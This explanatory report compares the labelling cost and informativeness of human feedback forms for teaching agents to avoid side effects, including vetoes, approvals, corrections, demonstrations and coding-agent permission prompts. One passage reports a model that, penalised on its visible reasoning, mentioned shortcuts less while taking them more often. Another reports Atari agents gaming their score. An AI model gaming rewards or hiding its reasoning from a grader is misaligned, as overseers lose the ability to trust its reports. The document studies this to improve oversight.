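# Which kinds of human feedback most cheaply teach an agent what to avoid

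## Teaching an agent what to avoid, and what the teaching costs

In machine learning, human feedback is what people tell a system about its behaviour to improve that behaviour. The system is often an agent, a program or robot that takes a series of actions to achieve an objective. Its policy is the rule that picks an action in each situation, and its reward is a number that scores an action or a whole run of actions. Traditionally, a designer writes the reward by hand, and the agent uses trial and error to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Good rewards are hard to write, though. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the main alternative, in which people judge samples of behaviour, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the agent uses the model's scores as its reward.

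Much of what people want from an agent is for it to leave certain things alone. For example, a delivery robot in an office building might have the objective of taking the shortest path to the recipient's desk. That path crosses a narrow lobby, past a vase on a low stand, and the robot sometimes clips the stand and breaks the vase. Its score doesn't drop, because the objective doesn't include vases. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, call this a negative side effect, meaning an unwanted effect that occurs in addition to the intended ones because the agent's knowledge or objective is incomplete. The objective may be sensible but leave something out. In their example, a self-driving car that optimizes only for travel time drives through puddles at full speed and soaks people on the pavement. They also distinguish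 side effects that can be undone, such as marks on a wall that can be painted over, from those that can't, such as a broken vase.

For harms that are undesirable but not dangerous, Saisubramanian and colleagues describe keeping the agent's original objective and adding a penalty function, a learned score for how bad each action is. The robot can then weigh the length of a detour against the penalty for passing close to the stand. (Safety-critical harms, in their view, may require a redesign and new testing.) The agent can learn the penalties from people, but this takes their time and effort, especially when giving feedback requires constant watching or hard thinking.

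### Seven things a person can do about the vase

The person who gives the feedback is the labeller, whether a crowd worker, an expert or the owner of the vase.

| Form of feedback | What the labeller does | What the labeller could have done instead |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Watches the robot brush past the vase and marks the pass "bad" | Mark it "good" |
| Veto | Stops the robot as it is about to turn into the lobby | Let it go on |
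| Correction | Takes the robot's path and bends the stretch by the vase away from the stand | Bend it some other way |
| Demonstration | Steers the robot from the mailroom to the desk by a route of the labeller's own | Take any other route |
| Ranking | Sees two recorded runs and picks the one that keeps clear of the vase | Pick the other run |
| Critique | Writes "you passed too close to the vase" about one run | Write any other comment |
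| Written rule | Writes "stay a metre away from anything breakable" | Write any other rule |

An approval is a yes-or-no judgement of one action or output. A veto stops a proposed action before it takes effect, so the robot can learn without breaking the vase. Corrections and demonstrations both show the robot something better, but a correction starts from what the robot did at the point where it went wrong, while a demonstration doesn't refer to the robot's behaviour. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) makes this distinction formally, defining a correction as a change that improves a given stretch of behaviour and a demonstration as a sample of the expert's own policy. A critique concerns one piece of behaviour, whereas a rule is meant to cover cases no robot has met yet, such as a new glass door or aquarium.

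Papers use different names for these kinds of feedback. Kaufmann and colleagues use "critique" for what this report calls an approval, and "correction" only for improvements that come after the run has ended. A ranking of two runs is often called a "comparison" or "preference".

### One model for all of them

A learning algorithm needs to turn a shove, a thumbs-down or a sentence into evidence about the reward. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, found one way to do it for every form. Treat whatever the person did as a choice from a set of options, work out which robot behaviour each option stands for, and assume that the person leans towards options that stand for better behaviour. The probability that a person gives response c is then

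P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

where r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that c stands for, the sum runs over every option c′ that was open to the person, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better one.

Suppose a labeller ranks two runs, one through the lobby and one around it, and the detour is truly better by 1. The formula simplifies to 1 / (1 + exp(−β)), so the labeller picks the detour 50% of the time when β is 0, 73% when β is 1, and 95% when β is 3. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that a person settles for good enough. The further the person's choices fall short of the best option on average, the lower β is.

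The robot learns by using the formula in reverse, to infer from a vote which hypothesis is more likely. Suppose it starts with two equally likely hypotheses: the detour is better by 1 because vases matter, or the lobby is better by 1 because only distance matters. One vote for the detour from a labeller with β = 1 raises the probability of the first hypothesis from 50% to 73%. The same vote from a labeller with β = 3 raises it to 95%. It takes three detour votes in a row from labellers with β = 1 to reach 95%.

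Rankings are easy to interpret because they compare runs directly. Other forms of feedback must first be translated into runs. Stopping the robot at the lobby door stands for going that far and staying put, while doing nothing stands for the run the robot was about to make, so a veto teaches the robot that staying at the door is better than what it had planned. A rule stands for all the routes that comply with it, each equally likely. People tend to judge a run against what they expected, so a label of "bad" stands for the run the labeller had expected to see, which the robot has to infer.

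The forms of feedback also differ in what they teach about. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world in which a robot has to reach a goal and can cross and dirty a rug on the way. A ranking of two runs that both reach the goal rules out every reward under which crossing the rug is good, but teaches nothing about the goal. A demonstration teaches about the rug, the dirt and the goal together. A correction teaches nearly as much as a demonstration, but nothing about the goal, since every corrected path ends there. Feedback that leaves out the goal may be enough to teach avoidance alone, since the delivery robot already has the desk's location.

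So one demonstration can reveal more about the reward than one ranking can. But *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that, with unlimited teaching time, rankings can leave strictly less doubt about the reward than demonstrations or corrections can. This is because a ranking can compare any two runs, while the other two forms give information only about runs from the same starting point. The proof describes the limit of what teaching could achieve, and most budgets run out long before reaching it.

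The model's weak point is that the robot mostly has to assume which options the person was choosing from. If a cleaner stops the robot because the floor is wet, the robot will treat the stop as evidence against the lobby itself. It also matters which other forms of feedback the person could have given. Jeon and colleagues simulated a person who could either correct a robot or switch it off near a patch of lava. When every correction led through the lava, the person sensibly switched the robot off. A robot that took the unused corrections into account inferred with more confidence that lava was bad than one that ignored them. Jeon and colleagues left the question of how well real people give each form of feedback for later work, and Kaufmann and colleagues observe that many studies in the field test their methods on simulated feedback. There is little reason to expect the same β when a person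 drives a robot as when that person clicks on one of two videos.

### How much one answer can carry

The unit for the content of an answer is the bit, the information in one toss of a fair coin. Choosing one of eight equally likely options carries 3 bits, since 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. A yes-or-no label carries at most 1 bit, and only when yes and no are equally likely beforehand. If a share p of the items is harmful, the average content of a label is

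H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At a harm rate of 1%, a label provides about 0.08 bit of information on average. A labeller who watches a hundred runs, one of which ends in a broken vase, provides about 8 bits, compared with 100 bits if the runs were evenly split between good and bad. The single "bad" label provides 6.6 of the 8 bits, and the ninety-nine "good" labels together provide the rest. At a harm rate of one in a thousand, the average drops to about 0.01 bit per label.

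Those figures assume a labeller who never errs. In the two-hypothesis example above, an answer carries 0.72 bits if it comes from the labeller with β = 3, but only 0.16 bits if it comes from the labeller with β = 1.

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) classifies forms of feedback by how many options the person giving it has. There are two options for a good-or-bad judgement, a stop or a choice between two runs, more for a ranking of several runs, and practically no limit for demonstrations and for corrections of continuous movement. More options let the feedback carry more information, but that information may not be about the harm. A demonstrated route from the mailroom to the desk may involve thirty turns, only one of which has to do with the vase.

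### Four costs that go by one name

Richer answers usually take more work. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) list this trade-off among the method's fundamental problems, which better engineering within the method would not remove. They say that picking a label takes little effort but goes wrong when the list lacks the right one, and that comparisons do not show how strong a preference is. In their account, corrections take considerable effort and depend on the labeller's skill, while language conveys a great deal per response but is hard to turn into a reward. The point about language is now the most dated, because Kaufmann and colleagues already describe systems in which a language model reads the comments and rewrites the reward as program code.

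These studies measure "effort" and "cost" in several ways, most often by the number of queries, meaning questions put to the labeller. *Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading that count can be. The researchers trained a program to tell positive words from negative ones with three kinds of question. They timed paid online participants on the questions that involve several words, and simulated the answers from existing crowd ratings.

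| Question | Most it can carry | Time per question | Questions to reach 75% accuracy | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1 bit | 4.4 s | 1,310 | 95 min |
| Pick the most positive or negative of four words and label it | 3 bits | 6.5 s | 468 | 51 min |
| Rank four words and mark where the positive ones end | 6.9 bits | 17.3 s | 191 | 55 min |

The last column is the product of the two before it. The number of questions falls almost exactly in proportion as the bits rise, and ranking needs by far the fewest. Ranking has a sevenfold advantage over single labels in questions but less than a twofold advantage in minutes, and picking one word of four takes no more minutes than ranking.

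Labeller minutes are a better measure, provided they include everyone's time. *EgoLoAF* (2026), a project on humanoid robots, collected demonstrations either by steering the robot remotely, which took two people, or by recording one person doing the task from that person's own viewpoint. The recordings took as little as an eighth of the person-hours. Comparisons also depend on whether time is measured per pair of answers or per training example. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), labellers who marked good and bad passages in two chatbot answers spent 455 seconds on each pair, against 419 for those who only chose the better answer. Marking took 9% longer per pair but less than a ninth of the time per training example, since each disliked passage could yield a further example. Neither figure measures how many bad answers the trained model stopped giving.

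The cost of human feedback is the time it takes multiplied by a wage, and the wage is often an assumption. *LINEAGE* (2026), a benchmark built on scientific papers, prices human sorting at 20 to 60 seconds a paper and $10 an hour, or about $7,000 to $20,000 for 121,048 papers. Harmlessness judgements in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) took 56 seconds on average, so each would cost 16 cents at the same rate. The same judgement would cost $1.56 from a specialist paid ten times as much, so a quick approval from a specialist can cost more than a slow correction from someone else.

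Mental effort is the fourth cost, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index. Metz and colleagues group it with time under "ease", but time does not measure how tiring a task is, physically or mentally. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), people who answered preference questions rated the physical demand at 3.8, while a separate group who corrected a robot arm by moving it by hand rated theirs at 31.7. The researchers found no evidence that answering questions was more mentally demanding than making corrections.

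None of the four costs measures harm. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) put 44 people in a virtual workshop with a robot and had them judge whether it kept enough distance. Some were prompted after every third crate, while others gave their judgement whenever they chose. Prompted participants gave 9.2 answers each, against 5.2 for the others, with no credible difference in mental effort or seconds per answer. But 93% of the prompted answers were positive, against 78% of the volunteered ones, and they matched how safe people felt much less closely. The wording of the question and the timing of the prompts, which came just as the robot finished a delivery, may explain part of this.

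A fair comparison between forms of feedback measures human time per harm avoided, such as the total hours labellers spend for each vase the trained robot no longer breaks. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026), a review of software that learns to outline objects in images from people's corrections, similarly calls on researchers to look past the number of labels to what changes once the learner has used them. Few studies report such measures. Of the 20 robot studies that Coroiu and colleagues reviewed, eight counted the data points they collected and five measured mental load, and the review names only one that timed each query.

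## Approvals and vetoes

To approve or veto an action, the labeller only has to answer yes or no. Teaching an agent from these answers usually takes four steps. The developer chooses which of the agent's actions to show, and the labeller says yes or no to each. A learning algorithm then trains a classifier to predict the labeller's answers for actions that nobody has judged. Finally, the developer uses these predictions either to penalise the agent for actions the labeller would probably veto or to block those actions.

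The classifier produces a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the labeller is to object. The system can use this score as a penalty that lowers the agent's reward, or it can block any proposed action that scores above a threshold and carry out a safe one instead. Blocking works even on a robot that has learned nothing. With a penalty, the robot has to learn to avoid the action, and it will still take the shorter route if the gain outweighs the penalty.

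A low threshold stops more harm but also more harmless actions. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) suggests starting very low and raising the threshold until the agent can learn its task. The developer also has to decide whether the system replaces a blocked action with a fixed safe move or refuses it and lets the agent choose again.

Reviewing time depends heavily on which actions the developer shows people. Showing every action is simple but slow. A random sample is quicker and gives a fair estimate of the harm rate, but when harms are rare it contains hardly any of them, and the developer may have to look for more.

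### Judging afterwards and stopping beforehand

A labeller who gives approvals after the robot acts knows whether it knocked over the vase, and can work from recordings at any hour and speed. But a real vase has to fall before the labeller can disapprove, unless the robot practises in simulation. Saunders and colleagues point out that an agent that learns purely by trial and error won't avoid a bad action until it has tried that action or a similar one.

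A veto prevents the damage, but the labeller has to predict what would have happened. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in a small grid world with pits of lava, where reaching the goal earns 1 point and falling into lava loses 200. When the agent tries to step into the lava, the labeller blocks the step and sends the agent a reward of −200 or lower. The agent gets no sign that a person intervened, so its data records the blocked step and the penalty as if they came from the environment.

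A veto is enough to keep the agent out of a situation, but the agent never finds out what would have happened there, so a mistaken veto may go undiscovered. For example, if a labeller always stops a robot at the lobby door to protect a vase, the robot will never produce evidence that the veto was unnecessary, even if the vase is plastic and bolted to its stand.

Vetoes also work only if the agent acts slowly enough for a person to step in and the harm can still be avoided at the last moment. Saunders and colleagues call such harms "locally avoidable". In the video game Pong, a paddle about to enter a forbidden part of the screen can still turn back. But the mistake that loses a point often comes hundreds of frames before the ball goes past, so a veto on the last frame would be too late.

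Doing nothing counts as a yes, so a labeller who looks away while the robot enters the lobby adds that trip to the training data as "safe". Asking for an explicit yes removes some of this ambiguity, but the labeller then has to respond to every action.

### Strict and lenient approval

The labeller also needs to know how bad something must be to warrant rejection. Under strict approval, the labeller rejects every harm, however small, and under lenient approval, only severe harm. Either way, the agent misses something, as a made-up choice of routes for the delivery robot shows.

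| Route | Length | Harm | Strict answer | Lenient answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the lobby | 20 m | Breaks the vase | Bad | Bad |
| Along the corridor | 25 m | Scuffs the wall | Bad | Good |
| Round the back | 60 m | None | Good | Good |

Suppose the robot treats each "bad" as equal to 100 extra metres. Under strict approval it goes round the back and harms nothing. But if someone locks the back door, it goes through the lobby and breaks the vase, because both remaining routes are labelled "bad", with no indication of which harm is worse, and the lobby is 5 metres shorter. Under lenient approval the robot scuffs the wall on every trip, because a scuffed wall gets the same label as no harm. It would do this even if the clean route were only one metre longer than the corridor.

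A second question fixes much of this. The labeller judges strictly, and says whether the harm was severe only after judging an item "bad". At a harm rate of 1%, that adds about one question per hundred items.

When people can block an agent's actions, lenient approval is usually better, because a strict standard would almost constantly interrupt a robot that is still learning. Saunders and colleagues had their labellers block only "catastrophic" actions, meaning those that are never acceptable, even at the start of training. In their example, a car may drive slowly while it learns but may never hit a pedestrian.

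Abel and colleagues work out how lenient a labeller must be when the labeller's judgement is imperfect. Suppose the labeller can estimate how good each action is, but each estimate may be off by up to e in either direction. If the labeller blocks only actions that look more than 2e worse than the best-looking one, the best action always survives, because it can look at most e worse than it is and a rival can look at most e better. Actions up to 4e worse than the best can also survive, because they may look only 2e worse, but anything worse than that is blocked. With estimates accurate to within 5 points, the labeller has to tolerate apparent losses of up to 10 points and real losses of up to 20. A stricter labeller would block more bad actions but might also block the best one. Abel and colleagues tested their methods with programs in the labeller's place, because a real person would have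 had too much work and slowed the training down.

### Four and a half hours of Atari

Saunders and colleagues had people oversee agents learning to play three Atari video games, and measured how long the oversight took. They declared one outcome in each game to be a catastrophe. For about the first 4.5 hours of training, one of two members of the research team watched every frame of a slowed-down game. When the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, this labeller blocked the action, substituted a safe one and gave the agent a penalty. The system stored each situation, the proposed action and whether the labeller had blocked it.

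The researchers then paused the game and trained an image classifier on those records to imitate the labeller. The classifier took over the blocking while the agent trained at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with the classifier blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
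| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, down from 0.005 with no oversight |

Without oversight, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game, so in Pong and Space Invaders the labeller spent less than two seconds for each catastrophe avoided. This figure overstates the method's efficiency, because an untrained agent makes mistakes constantly and the researchers had picked two simple kinds of catastrophe for the experiment.

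The Pong classifier was also reusable. Saunders and colleagues attached it to agents with other designs and to one they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. The classifier blocked every catastrophe, and the agents still mastered the game. A developer who tries ten agents on the same task may therefore need human supervision only once.

#### Why the penalty alone failed

The researchers also trained agents that were penalized for catastrophic actions but not blocked from taking them. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the best total score the agent could earn, so causing a catastrophe could never give it a net gain. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but the rate did not appear to be falling toward zero in any of the three games.

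In Pong the cause was catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an old lesson while learning new ones. A skilled agent seldom goes near the forbidden zone, so its recent experience contains few examples of the penalty. The researchers tested this by counting how often a blocked agent still attempted the catastrophe. An ordinary agent averaged 0.012 attempts per game. With random exploration switched off, the rate was higher, at 0.079. With further learning switched off instead, it fell to 0.003, and with both off it was zero. Even after an agent had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing the catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and three in ten.

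This is good evidence for keeping a block in place after training, at least when the agent continues to learn. It comes from small networks in a simple game, so it is weaker evidence of how quickly a modern agent would forget.

#### Twenty minutes of repairs

Road Runner was harder because the agent could score more by losing a life at the right moment and replaying part of the first level than by playing the difficult second level. An early version of the classifier kept deaths rare for 16 million frames. Then the agent learned to die by running along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the Coyote, its pursuer. The classifier had apparently learned too little about that part of the screen, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

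Saunders and colleagues looked for wrong labels in the 20,000 frames they had used as training data. They reviewed whole episodes and also checked frames where the classifier disagreed with the label, which is much quicker than labelling everything twice. They spent 20 minutes correcting the mistakes, which added about 7% to the original 4.5 hours of labelling. After they retrained the classifier, the average death rate fell by a factor of 20, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

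The repair took 20 minutes, and it's hard to think of another use of that time that would have achieved as much. There are few harmful examples, so each wrong label among them does a lot of damage. But this was one repair in one game, and the agent still died about once every 10,000 frames.

### The price of waiting for a catastrophe

Saunders and colleagues also derived a formula for the labeller's time. The total is the time per item multiplied by the number of items. The number of items depends on how many catastrophes the classifier needs as examples, and on how many items the labeller has to sit through to see each one. So

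human time = seconds per item × items per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the labeller took 0.8 seconds per item, one item in 166 was a catastrophe, and the classifier needed 120 examples of catastrophes. That gives a labelling time of 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

The harm rate was that high only because the agent was a beginner. After about 200,000 frames it had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, and it attempted a catastrophe roughly once in every 100,000 frames. If the researchers had started with an agent this careful, collecting the same 120 examples of this simple mistake would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds. That is about 110 days of continuous watching, or more than 330 eight-hour shifts. At $10 an hour, the cost would have risen from $44 to nearly $27,000.

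Under the formula, quicker labelling could shorten the job at most eightfold, because Saunders and colleagues put the fastest possible human answer at 0.1 seconds. A classifier that learned from 12 examples would shorten it tenfold. But the number of items per catastrophe accounts for most of the labelling time, and it differs by a factor of 600 between the two cases. Lenient approval can therefore take more labelling time than it seems to. If only one harm in ten is severe, the labeller has to watch ten times as many items to collect the same number of severe examples.

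Approvals take up more of the labeller's time as the agent improves. An agent that learns quickly may even increase the labeller's total hours, because it stops making the mistakes needed to train the classifier. Developers therefore have a reason to collect vetoes early, while the agent still makes many mistakes, provided that a simulation or a reliable block keeps them harmless.

Early collection doesn't help with harms that only an experienced agent can reach. In another Atari game, Montezuma's Revenge, the agent can die by walking off ledges in many rooms. Saunders and colleagues estimated that agents of the time might need 100 million frames to reach all of them, and that a person would need at least a year to watch those frames. Agents have become far more capable since 2017, so the estimate is out of date, but the viewing time for any rare harm is still the number of frames the agent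 needs to reach it multiplied by the time a person takes to watch each one.

One proposed remedy is to call the labeller only when the agent enters an unfamiliar situation. In some tasks, the system could delay an unfamiliar action until a labeller has reviewed it. The program that decides when to call must then never miss a new kind of catastrophe. Another proposal is to have the labeller explain what made an action catastrophic, which takes longer per example but might reduce the number of examples needed.

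### Yes and no in real time

Ordinary users can also give approvals while using the agent for something else. Suhr and Artzi (2022) tried this in *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, using a game in which a person and an agent collect matching cards together. The person types instructions, such as where to go and which card to take, and can press a "good" or "bad" button at any time while the agent carries them out.

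It is hard to tell which action a button press refers to. Suhr and Artzi shifted each press back by 0.2 seconds to allow for reaction time, then assigned it to the action under way at that earlier moment. If an action received several presses, they used the majority judgment. This labelled about 63% of actions. Since people often wait a few steps before judging a move, they also tried giving each unlabelled action the next label if one came within eight actions. This raised the labelled share to 82%. About 7% of the labels were wrong with either method.

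Suhr and Artzi retrained the agent after each of eleven rounds, and the share of instructions it carried out correctly rose from 66.7% to 82.1%. The experiment covered 46,573 instructions and cost $15,944, about 34 cents each. About a fifth of the improvement came from the users, who learned to give instructions that suited the agent. When people played with the first and last versions in random order, without knowing which was which, the first scored 70.4% and the last 83.6%.

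The "bad" presses were a small minority, but they helped. In a separate experiment, an agent that learned from the "good" presses alone reached 76.8% in the fourth round, against 81.0% for one that learned from both. "Bad" presses became rarer as the agent improved, falling from 10.1% of actions in the first round to 4.7% in the last. The same thing happened in Pong, on a much larger scale. Suhr and Artzi measured success at following instructions, and most of the errors they counted were harmless, so their results are better evidence that the method can teach a task than that it can teach an agent to avoid rare damage.

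### What a click on "approve" is worth

Coding agents, which write and run software for their users, now collect approvals on a very large scale. In many products, the agent has to ask permission before it runs a command or changes a file, and the user can veto each request. Users' answers cost the developer almost nothing, which makes them tempting as training data.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Most commands are routine and should be approved, so a high rate isn't alarming in itself. The important measure is how often users reject the commands they should reject.

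Anthropic had a research vendor test this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. At some point in each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% of testers caught the command when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own code and had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic also published the study to support a product change that replaces most of these prompts with an automatic check. But the refusal rate was so low that the conclusion would hold even if the study exaggerated the problem considerably.

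If real users behave like the testers, the two sets of figures give a rough estimate of how strong each answer is as evidence. Users approve about 86% of dangerous commands and about 97% of ordinary ones. A yes therefore multiplies the odds that a command is safe by only about 1.1 (0.97 / 0.864), while a no multiplies the odds that it is dangerous by about 4.5 (0.136 / 0.03). After 50 prompts, a yes is practically no evidence of safety, and a no multiplies the odds of danger by less than 2.

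Even a refusal is weak evidence that a command is dangerous. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, the chance that a refused command is dangerous is still below half a percent, because people refuse commands for many other reasons. A classifier trained on raw permission answers would mostly learn people's habits. It makes more sense to treat approvals as carrying almost no information and have someone review the refusals. Anthropic used refusals this way when it assembled a test set of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Some came from sessions in which an employee had denied the action, and others from later reports.

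Users seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans the same coding agent presents for approval. By the formula for the information in a yes-or-no answer, each answer can carry up to 0.97 bit at a 39% rejection rate, compared with 0.19 bit at 3%. But users may reject a plan because it is clumsy or misses the point, so much of that information may have nothing to do with harm.

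The prompts also lead people to stop answering them. Anthropic found that 62% of users had switched the checks off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. A single approval then covers actions the user has never seen.

The automatic check that replaces the user is a language model applying written criteria, so it doesn't learn directly from approvals. In the test with the dangerous commands, it blocked 89%. The 52 real actions were harder, and Anthropic reports that it missed 17% of them while wrongly blocking 0.4% of ordinary actions. A more cautious first stage, used alone, would have missed only 6.6%, but it would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. In many of the misses, the model identified the action as dangerous but mistook something the user had said or approved earlier for permission. People who build systems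 on approvals have to decide how much each approval covers, and the safest reading is that it covers only the action shown.

### Penalties on what the labeller can see

Labellers can approve only what they see, and a penalty may change what is visible without changing what the agent does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an example from Google. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning a high score without doing the task as intended) was accidentally applied to the reasoning the model writes before answering. The penalty was automatic and involved no human veto.

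According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), whose main figures Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, though the evidence comes from one small run that wasn't part of any production model.

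Human approvals could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the labeller judges the delivery robot by its own trip reports and rejects every report that mentions the vase. The robot can satisfy the labeller by avoiding the vase or by leaving it out of the report, and leaving it out doesn't require a detour. Both get the same label, but a labeller who checks the lobby can tell them apart.

Anthropic designed its automatic check to receive the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to win approval. When the company tried including the explanations and the output of the agent's tools, the check became worse at catching actions that the user hadn't authorised.

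## Corrections and demonstrations

Corrections and demonstrations show a robot how to reach a desk without crossing the lobby, whereas a veto only keeps it out of the lobby. To correct or demonstrate, though, the labeller has to be able to do at least part of the robot's job.

In a demonstration, the labeller performs the whole task, for example by steering the robot remotely or moving its arm by hand. The system records each situation and what the labeller did in it. The simplest learning method, behaviour cloning, trains the robot to take the labeller's action in similar situations. Other methods infer a reward from the labeller's choices.

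A labeller gives a correction by watching the agent and taking over when something goes wrong. The system records the situation, the agent's action and the labeller's replacement action. In one example from *Learning from Human Driving* (2026), which collected corrections in a driving simulator, the agent set the steering to −0.16 and the labeller changed it to −0.34. A demonstration would have recorded only the labeller's steering.

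### Routes the labeller didn't take

Suppose a labeller demonstrates the delivery by taking the 25-metre corridor. The robot learns that the corridor is acceptable, but has to guess why the labeller didn't use the 20-metre lobby, which was harmful, or the 60-metre route round the back, which was only long.

The robot can make a better guess if it knows what else the labeller cares about. In constraint inference, the robot compares what the labeller did with what they would have done if every route were allowed, and looks for a prohibition that explains the difference. Suppose labellers prefer short routes, with β = 0.2 per metre in the formula for human choices. If every route were allowed, they would take the lobby 73% of the time and the corridor 27%. If the lobby were forbidden, they would almost always take the corridor. One corridor demonstration therefore raises the probability that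 the lobby is forbidden from 50% to 79%, and three raise it to 98%.

Safe demonstrations can reveal a forbidden shortcut, but they teach the robot practically nothing about a forbidden detour such as the back route, because labellers would hardly ever go that way even if it were allowed. Demonstrations can also mislead the robot. If the labeller took the corridor to greet a colleague, the robot will wrongly infer that there is a problem with the lobby.

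Demonstrations also don't cover situations the labeller never enters. A skilled labeller steers down the middle of a corridor, so the robot has no example of what to do when it drifts towards the wall. It may then make a worse mistake and end up somewhere less familiar. In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) give these compounding errors as a reason to let people step in while the robot is acting. Corrections then come from the situations the robot gets into.

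A poor demonstration may also reflect the controls rather than the person's wishes. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa, 2021) cites a study in which people did an assembly task by hand and then by guiding a robot arm. There was almost no correlation between how well they did the task by hand and how well they did it with the arm.

### Failing on purpose

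A labeller can also demonstrate the harm, for example by driving a robot into a cardboard vase and marking the run as a failure. But if the robot treats the whole run as bad, it will also learn to avoid the harmless driving before the crash. Adding a safe run that is identical until shortly before the crash helps the robot rule out everything the two runs share as the cause of the failure. Accidental failures can serve the same purpose if somebody finds and labels them.

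Software can also turn demonstrations of success into examples of failure. Bıyık, in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, describes ReWiND, a method that plays part of a demonstration video forwards and then backwards, so that a robot reaching for a cup seems to drop it. In a six-frame example, the clip runs forward for four frames and back for two, and the reward model learns that progress rises from 1/6 to 4/6 and then falls to 2/6. This takes no extra human time, but it teaches the robot only about lost progress, not about side effects, because a rewound delivery never shows the robot hitting the vase.

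### What a correction says about the other actions

Suppose the robot is at the lobby door and can go forward, turn left, turn right or wait. Only going forward breaks the vase. The robot starts to go forward, and the labeller turns it left.

| Action | Actual effect | Label if "everything else is wrong" | Label if "left beats forward" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Harmless | Good | Better than forward |
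| Forward | Breaks the vase | Bad (true warning) | Worse than left |
| Right | Harmless | Bad (false warning) | None |
| Wait | Harmless | Bad (false warning) | None |

The stricter reading makes two of the three warnings false, and the false share grows with the number of actions. Schmittle and colleagues simulated a small racecar that chose among 64 short paths. One of their methods gave the teacher's path a loss of 0 and every other path a loss of 100. If only one path were harmful, 62 of the 63 warnings would be false. That may be acceptable when the aim is to copy the teacher's favourite path, but a penalty function built this way would penalize waiting as much as breaking the vase. A demonstration read this way produces the same labels, and the robot can't tell which of the three warnings matters most.

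Reading the correction as "left beats forward" avoids the false warnings. Schmittle and colleagues show how a method called coactive learning does this when the robot scores each action by a weighted sum of its features:

new weights = old weights + features of the labeller's action − features of the robot's action

Suppose the features are whether a route passes the vase (1 or 0) and its length in tens of metres. The robot starts with weights of 0 and −1, so the lobby scores −2 and the corridor −2.5. A correction from the lobby to the corridor changes the weights by −1 and +0.5, to −1 and −0.5. The lobby still scores −2, but the corridor now scores −1.25, so the robot switches to the corridor after one correction.

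The update also halves the weight on length, only because the safer route was longer. An update from a comparison gives some credit to every difference between the two actions, including irrelevant ones. The comparison also doesn't show how bad going forward was, so a second question about severity is useful here too.

Corrections can still teach more than vetoes such as stops. In *Learner and Teacher Perspectives on Learning Rewards*, Larian, Belsare and colleagues used a six-cell grid to compare forms of feedback by how many possible rewards remained consistent with each. Stops left the most uncertainty, followed by demonstrations, corrections and pairwise comparisons. A stop only compares the robot's path with a shortened version of that path, whereas a correction can include places that weren't on it. The ranking doesn't account for human time.

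### Mehta and Losey's unified method

Mehta and Losey, in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, train one reward model for a robot arm on all three forms. They turn each response into comparisons between paths:

- For a demonstration, a program bends the labeller's path into random, smooth variants. The model learns to score the original above them.
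- A correction has to score above the stretch of path it replaced, and above random variants of itself.
- A ranking provides only the comparisons the labeller made.

The model uses the formula for human choices to predict the winner of each comparison, and training adjusts the model to make the actual winners as probable as possible. The robot then plans the path with the highest predicted reward.

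The random variants introduce a mild form of the assumption that everything other than the labeller's correction is wrong. If a labeller moves the arm 15 cm away from a laptop, the model may learn that 20 cm is worse, even if the labeller would have been equally happy with 20 cm.

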